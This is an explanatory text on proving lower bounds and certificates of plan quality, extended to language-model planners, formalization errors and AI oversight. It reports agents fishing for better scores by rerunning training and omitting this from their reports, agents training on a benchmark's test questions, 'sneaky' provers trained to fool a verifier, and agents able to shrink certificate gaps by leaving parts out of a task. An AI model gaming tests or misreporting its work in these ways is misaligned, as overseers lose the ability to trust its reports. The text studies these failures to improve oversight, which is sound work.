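| What the model produces | cost shares for each state | a program that chooses patterns | a heuristic, a proof and assumption checks |
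| Tasks solved | 137 of 348 | 61 of 210 | 348 of 1,170 |
| Tasks solved by the best baseline | 285 | 75 | 272 |
| Model needed for each new task | yes | no | no |

So far, only the heuristics with proofs have beaten the best planner that does not use learning. One likely reason is that their formulas take little time to evaluate, while cost partitioning has to look up or recompute distances in many abstractions. A formula can also express facts about a whole task, such as a shortage of spanners, that small patterns miss. But formulas do not always give higher estimates than cost partitioning. In the toy building, the best cost shares prove the optimal cost of 7, while the formula gives only 6.

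A network that predicts cost shares gives a valid bound even on tasks unlike its training examples, though the bound may be poor. LeanPlan gives no bound if a task fails the assumption checks or if the agent never completes a proof for the domain. Cost partitioning also works with any action costs.

An outsider doesn't have to trust the language model or neural network in any of these systems. With cost partitioning, however, they must trust the planner's ordinary code for building abstractions and computing distances, which has no machine-checked proof. To verify a single bound without trusting that code, they could ask for the cost shares and the distance tables. A checker would confirm that each action's shares add up to no more than its cost, that every table is zero at the goal, and that no action lowers a table's entry by more than the action's share for that table. The sum of the entries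 for the initial state is then a proved lower bound.

Certifying a whole A* search this way would take much more data. Barral and colleagues' network predicts new shares for every state, so each state the search leaves unexplored could need its own set of tables. Phung and colleagues' planner computes new shares only once every 1,000 explored states, so it would need far fewer tables. A planner would have to express this reasoning efficiently as inequalities over 0-1 variables to log it in Dold and colleagues' format.

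LeanPlan's guarantee that a plan is optimal depends on its verified search, so an outsider has to run the planner or know that someone else did. The proved heuristics could also remove this requirement, because they give LeanPlan the proof of admissibility that a certificate for an A* search needs. If the planner also wrote out the explored states with their *g* values, a checker could use the proved heuristic to apply the four tests described earlier and confirm the optimal cost without relying on the search.

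## Language-model agents and the limits of certification

In *LeanPlan*, a language model writes a heuristic once per domain, and an ordinary search then finds each plan. People also ask language models to write plans directly, or to do tasks that nobody has described formally. How much a certificate can cover depends on which part of the work the model does and whether the task has a formal description.

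### Plans written by language models

A few years ago, language models failed at even simple planning tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) measured how much this has changed in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later revised to add newer models. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Each model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and had to write the whole plan without tools. VAL then checked the plan. A second version of each task replaced all the names with random strings, so that models could not rely on words such as "truck".

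| Planner or model | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

LAMA and Scorpion Maidu are conventional planners that accept any valid plan, and Scorpion Maidu won the track for such planners in the 2023 competition. Each ran on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes, while the language models need large clusters of GPUs.

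VAL can show that a plan works, but not that it is good. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that generates plans with a language model alone and guarantees that they are optimal. In Blocksworld, where a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks, Gemini's reasoning shows that it often puts every block on the table and then rebuilds the towers, even when part of a tower could stay where it is.

Measuring the quality of such plans requires knowing the optimal cost. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) uses Blocksworld tasks for which a formula gives the optimal cost. In one task with 50 blocks, block 3 has to end up on block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3, and three are on top of block 16. The hand holds one block at a time, so each of these ten blocks needs one action to lift it and another to put it down, and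 block 3 needs two more. Every plan therefore has at least 22 actions, and clearing both blocks before moving block 3 takes exactly 22.

A* with the LM-cut heuristic solved none of these tasks within 60 seconds. LM-cut ignores delete effects, so it treats the hand as always empty and does not count the ten actions that put blocks down. Its estimate for the example is at most 12.

Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. In the set with one goal block per tower, it produced valid plans for about 58 per cent of the tasks and optimal plans for 21 per cent. Bohnet and colleagues also describe its valid plans in this set as strictly optimal, which does not fit these figures. With two goal blocks per tower, it produced valid plans about as often, but optimal plans for only 10 per cent of the tasks. The valid plans typically had a cost 25 to 35 per cent higher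 than necessary, and a validator does not distinguish them from optimal ones.

### What the model writes and what a checker confirms

| The model writes | Source of the lower bound | What the checks establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| the plan | a planner or solver | the plan is within the stated gap | whether the formal task is the right one |
| the formal task | a certifying planner or solver | the plan is within the stated gap for that task | whether the task matches the request |
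| the bound and its proof | the model | the bound is valid | whether the formal task is the right one |

If a language model writes only the plan, all the certificates described so far work unchanged. For example, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan with 1,729 steps for a task in Miconic, the lift domain. *LeanPlan*'s formula for that domain can supply the lower bound if the task passes the assumption checks.

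A language model can also help with the search. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, a model writes heuristics as Python functions. The resulting plans are always valid because the planner applies the actions itself, but the heuristics are not proven admissible, so they give no lower bound.

### Bounds found with AI systems

A few AI systems have helped prove bounds, which is harder than writing a plan. Problem 2096 in QPLIB, a public library of difficult optimisation problems, has 300 yes-or-no variables and 6,925 constraints. Du, Yi and Shen (2026), in *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning*, showed that it is equivalent to a grouping problem. A solution divides 25 items into groups, each with a capacity limit, and incurs a penalty for every pair of items in different groups. If every pair were separated, the penalties would total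 9,255,176. Each group removes the penalties for the pairs inside it.

The certificate consists of 25 whole numbers, one price per item. In every permitted group, the members' prices add up to at least the amount that the group saves. Since each item belongs to exactly one group, no division can save more than the sum of all the prices, which is 2,229,456. Every solution therefore costs at least

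9,255,176 − 2,229,456 = 7,025,720,

and Du and colleagues have a division into six groups that costs exactly this much. These prices are a dual solution, like the numbers for the robots and depots in the assignment problem.

The checker has to test the prices against every permitted group. It goes through all 245,505 sets of up to six items and finds 14,981 permitted groups, none with six items. Adding an item never reduces the capacity a group uses, so no larger group is permitted either.

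The best published solution had been about half a per cent more expensive. The approach came from work with ZiYor, which Du and colleagues call a self-evolving AI system, and the search program used an ordinary solver. The check requires neither ZiYor nor the solver. This is a single problem with an unusually convenient structure, so the result does not show how often such a system would succeed on others.

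*RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that combined language models with solvers to resolve 52 of 217 open problems in MIPLIB, a library of integer programs. Such a result is only as trustworthy as the solver, unless the solver also logs a proof. In *NeuralCert* (2026), Claude models helped write and debug software that proves bounds for a mathematical problem. The final check uses exact arithmetic and no language model, so a mistake by Claude during development could not make a false bound pass a correct checker.

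### A valid certificate for the wrong problem

Most people who need a plan can describe what they want only in ordinary language. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a language model to translate such a description into PDDL and then passes the result to Fast Downward. If a certifying planner replaced Fast Downward, each plan could come with a proof that it is optimal for the PDDL task, but the proof would not reveal a mistake in the translation.

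In the timetable example from the discussion of linear programming, the student needs at least 6 units of research progress and 9 of course preparation. Suppose a language model writes 6 for both requirements. The solver then returns two hours of each activity, at a cost of 18. The multipliers 2 and 1 prove that this is optimal, because 2 × 6 + 1 × 6 = 18. The certificate is correct for the problem as written, but the student gets only 6 of the 9 units of preparation needed.

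*ModelEquivBench* (2026) measured how often such differences occur. Zhu and Xu gave three language models 173 optimisation problems, each in two forms, with one attempt at each and no chance to repair mistakes. Their program compared the resulting optimisation models with reference models. It uses Farkas multipliers to show that every solution of one model satisfies a constraint of the other. It can prove a difference by giving a solution that one model allows and the other forbids, such as the two hours of each activity in the student's timetable.

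| Language model | Attempts | Usable formal models | Proved different from the reference | Share of usable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 346 | 334 | 49 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 346 | 156 | 35 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 346 | 196 | 25 | 13% |

The last column is only a rough guide to the error rate. Some differences are harmless, such as when a model leaves out solutions that could never be the best. But for about one usable model in six, the program could not match the variables to those of the reference, so it could not detect most kinds of error. The test also requires a correct reference model, which a user with a new problem does not have.

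*RobustOPT* (2026) points out that a generated model can have the same optimal value as the reference and still be wrong, so comparing optimal costs is not enough either.

Without a reference, a user can still test how changes affect the formal model, as *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes. Suppose a model is supposed to plan deliveries by truck. If the trucks' capacity is set to zero, no plan should exist, so a model that still returns one is missing the capacity limit. The test runs only after a solver has proved that the changed problem has no solution, so it never rejects a faithful model. But it misses some errors, such as a truck capacity of 60 instead of 90, because the model still has no solution when the tester sets that capacity to zero.

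### Checking a rewritten model

Once a correct formal model exists, a checker can confirm that later changes keep it correct. This is useful because AI agents now rewrite integer programs to make them easier to solve, and an agent that accidentally drops a constraint may appear to have done very well.

RPX, the checker that Bai and colleagues built, accepts a rewritten model only if it comes with a proof that every solution of either model can be converted into a solution of the other of equal or lower cost. The two models then have the same optimal cost, so a lower bound proved for the rewritten model also holds for the original.

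The models may still allow different solutions. In one example, goods have to pass through two links in a row. The links cost 1 and 2 to open, and each unit delivered earns 2. An agent replaces the two decisions with a single decision to open both links for 3. The original model also allows opening only one link and delivering nothing, which the new model cannot express. RPX accepts the change because opening neither link costs less than opening one.

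Bai and colleagues tested RPX on AI-written versions of 240 standard problems, the largest with more than 27 million non-zero coefficients. RPX accepted all 240, taking 0.3 seconds for a typical certificate and 58 seconds for the slowest. It also rejected all 12,544 certificates the team had deliberately made invalid. The result shows that the format can cover many kinds of change, but because the team prepared the certificates after selecting the rewritten models, it doesn't show that agents' changes are always correct. They leave it to future work to have agents produce the certificates on their own. In the related system *FLARE* (2026), language models write Lean proofs that a rewritten model is correct.

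### Why open-ended work has no lower bound

A proof of a lower bound has to cover every possible plan. For the lift, a checker can do this by examining sixteen actions. A research project has no complete list of actions, because somebody may think of a method that nobody has written down.

A researcher can create a closed list by restricting the question. For example, a program can try each of 100 learning rates and find the best. This proves which of the 100 is best, but it gives no bound on what a different training method could achieve.

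Software has the same boundary between closed and open questions. Sorting five items by comparing two at a time takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case, because five items have 120 possible orders and six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 64. This lower bound is exact, because a method exists that never needs more than seven. But the bound assumes that comparing items is the only way to learn their order. Nobody can prove a comparable bound for "write a program that our staff will find easy to maintain", because there is no agreed way to measure how hard a program is to maintain.

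In a negotiation, the other party holds the missing information. A buyer who pays 90 for a machine may never learn whether the seller would have accepted 80. If a formal model gave the seller a fixed lowest price and a fixed set of replies, the buyer's plan could have a certificate, but the certificate would apply only to a seller who behaves like the one in the model.

### One job, divided into parts

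If a company asks an agent to improve how it trains a language model, some parts of the job are formal enough for a certificate.

A computer can carry out the steps of a training calculation in different orders, and the order affects its peak memory use. *Peak-Memory Schedules You Can Trust* (2026) compares the peak memory of orders found by a search with proved lower bounds. On 122 calculations from models that were not used to design the bounds, the two numbers matched in 115 cases, which proves that those orders are optimal. The gap was at most 1.5 per cent in six of the other cases, all training calculations, and 13 per cent in the seventh, which involved using a model after training. A typical certificate took 0.004 seconds.

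Another is the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The agent may want to choose K pieces that divide the company's documents into as few tokens as possible. *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026) gives lower bounds for this problem based on dual prices. Every place where a candidate piece occurs in the text gets a non-negative price. The checker then works out the bound as follows:

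1. For each document, find the cheapest way to divide it into pieces, where each piece costs 1 plus the price of that occurrence.
2. Add up the costs for all the documents.
3. For each candidate piece, add up the prices of all its occurrences.
4. Subtract the K largest of these sums from the total in step 2.

The result is a lower bound on the number of tokens for every choice of K pieces. For any such choice, the number of tokens plus their prices is at least the total in step 2. Those prices all belong to the K chosen pieces, so they add up to at most the amount subtracted in step 4.

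The agent might also have to distribute experiments among machines. If each machine runs one experiment and the costs are known, this is the assignment problem, which has short certificates.

None of these proofs shows that the training method is good. A tokenizer that produces the fewest tokens need not produce the model that predicts best, and a model may learn very little from a method that uses memory perfectly.

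*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) shows how researchers evaluate the part that has no lower bound. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors and asked them to invent a training method. The group compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol's method trained more slowly, and after an adjustment for this it achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

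The human method proves that a much better method than the agents' exists, but it doesn't show how good a method could be. In planning terms, it is another plan, and a lower-cost plan reduces the upper bound U on the optimal cost without raising the lower bound L. Even if an agent had beaten the human method, nobody would know how much further improvement was possible.

### Tests and the agent's own account

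Without a bound, an overseer has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the agent's own report. In Epoch's experiment, the agents' reports were misleading. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report did not mention them. Both reports also made the methods sound newer than they were.

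If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs is on average about 1.5 points above the true mean. A reader who sees only the best score cannot tell this apart from a real improvement. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using agents.

Tests run by someone else are better evidence, provided the agent cannot tamper with them. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports on a benchmark in which agents train other language models. The best agent raised the models' average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent, while human teams had reached 51.1 per cent. Some agents used the benchmark's test questions as training data or wrote them into their programs, so their scores no longer measured their ability to train models. A lower bound is harder to exploit in this way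 because the checker accepts it only if the proof is correct.

People can also grade open-ended work against a list of criteria. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models this way on tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. Such a score measures how much of the expected work was done. Grading takes a lot of human effort and, unlike checking a certificate, depends on the graders' judgement.

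### Training models to prove their answers

Developers could also train models so that a checker can confirm more of their output. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which learn to give each answer with a proof for a fixed checker to verify.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 36 the answer is 12, and the checker can easily confirm that 12 divides both. To prove that no larger number does, the model supplies the multipliers 1 and −2, because 1 × 84 − 2 × 36 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide 12, so it cannot be larger than 12. Like a certificate of plan quality, this proof pairs a valid solution with multipliers that rule out anything better.

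A small network trained only to give answers was nearly always right but gave no proofs. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it could prove its answer for about 60 per cent of inputs. Further training with the checker's decisions as the reward raised this to 78 per cent. Training on examples that included the intermediate steps of the calculation worked best, at 96 per cent. For the remaining inputs the user gets no proof, but the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

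The method works only on problems that already have a checker. In prover–verifier games, the checker is a neural network that learns alongside the prover. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school-level mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier network, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned to distinguish the correct solutions from the wrong ones.

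As training progressed, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but a model trained only to be correct solved more problems. The verifier also cannot guarantee that a solution is correct, because it was trained only against particular sneaky provers, and a more capable one might still produce a wrong solution that it accepts. To train the verifier, Kirchner and colleagues also had to know which answers were correct, which is rarely possible in open-ended research.

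### If certificates became compulsory

Competitions for logic solvers and hardware model checkers already require proofs, and developers have adapted their solvers to provide them. An overseer could set a similar rule for planning agents, or reward them for producing certificates during training. The effect would depend on how the rule compares plans and who writes the task.

The overseer should compare all plans for a task with the highest lower bound that anyone has proved, because a lower bound on cost applies to every plan for that task. Suppose planner X returns a plan of cost 110 with a proved lower bound of 100, and planner Y returns a plan of cost 104 for the same task with a bound of 80. By their own bounds, X's plan is at most 10 per cent above the optimum and Y's at most 30 per cent. X's bound, however, proves that Y's plan is at most 4 per cent above the optimum. A rule that rewarded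 the smaller gap between a plan and its own bound would favour the worse plan, and would teach planners to put effort into proofs instead of better plans.

This remedy works only if all the plans are for the same task. An agent that writes its own task description can reduce the gap to zero by leaving things out. In the earlier graph with three nodes, the direct road from S to G costs 3 and the route through A costs 2. If the agent omits the road to A, the direct road becomes optimal, and the agent can supply a valid certificate with a gap of zero. It could also omit a difficult part of the goal. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training that rewards small gaps would reinforce such omissions even if they began as accidents.

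An overseer can prevent this by fixing the formal task before the agent starts, or by requiring a proof like those for RPX whenever the agent changes it. That is harder in open-ended work, where much of the job is deciding what the task is. An agent under pressure to produce certificates might work on the tokenizer, which has a provable bound, and neglect the training method, which has none. When part of a plan has no provable bound, the overseer should treat the missing certificate as missing information, not as a fault in the plan.

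A small gap is also no evidence that a plan is safe. In the lift task, a plan's quality depends only on its number of actions, so an optimal plan can make one passenger wait until everybody else has arrived. Stuart Russell has pointed out more generally that a system which optimises some quantities will often push those left out of its objective to extreme values. A strict limit on the gap can make this worse. If a precaution that the formal task does not mention makes a plan 5 per cent longer, a 1 per cent limit would exclude that plan.

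If the overseer can describe the danger, the task should include it as a constraint. The validator then confirms that the plan satisfies this constraint, and the lower bound applies to the plans that do.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a framework for building safety arguments for AI systems in general from similar parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

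The certificate by Xie and Alanwar for two robot arms is a small example. Its world model is the geometry of the arms and shelves, its specification is that they never collide, and its proof that a path meets this specification is a chain of overlapping balls. The certificate would be useless if any of these were missing, because the geometry connects the joint angles to collisions, the specification states what must be proved, and the proof means the user doesn't have to trust the planner.

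The main argument for the framework is that the proof doesn't depend on the AI system's honesty or on anyone understanding how it works. A proof covers every situation in the model, whereas tests can cover only some, and a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Writing detailed models and proofs has always taken too much human labour for most uses, but AI systems can now do much of it. For example, language models wrote a large share of the proofs in the work on A* and planning certificates in Isabelle and Lean.

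Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. The model can be very accurate for an engineered system such as a computer chip, but Dickson argued that the threats that worry people most involve biology, human behaviour and whole societies, for which no adequate model exists or is likely to exist soon. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would have to predict its effects in a living body. Writing the specification is similarly difficult, because nobody knows how to define "harm" mathematically for every situation.

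Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replied to critics in 2025 that the guarantees are explicitly relative to a world model and can be limits on probability instead of certainties. A model may also be cautious without being detailed. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence not on an approved list, so the model would not need to predict what other sequences do. However, the synthesiser would also refuse harmless new sequences, including useful ones.

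A probability limit must also allow for mistakes in the model. Suppose a proof shows that, in the world model, the chance of a serious accident is at most one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, the overall limit is just over 1 per cent, and a stricter proof would hardly change it. Such errors arise even in a setting as simple as the robot arms, where another planner's supposedly obstacle-free regions led many of its paths into the shelves. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI therefore propose to keep comparing the world model with what happens, and to hand control to a simple, well-understood fallback system as soon as the two differ. This helps when errors show up gradually, but not when the first sign of an error is the accident itself.
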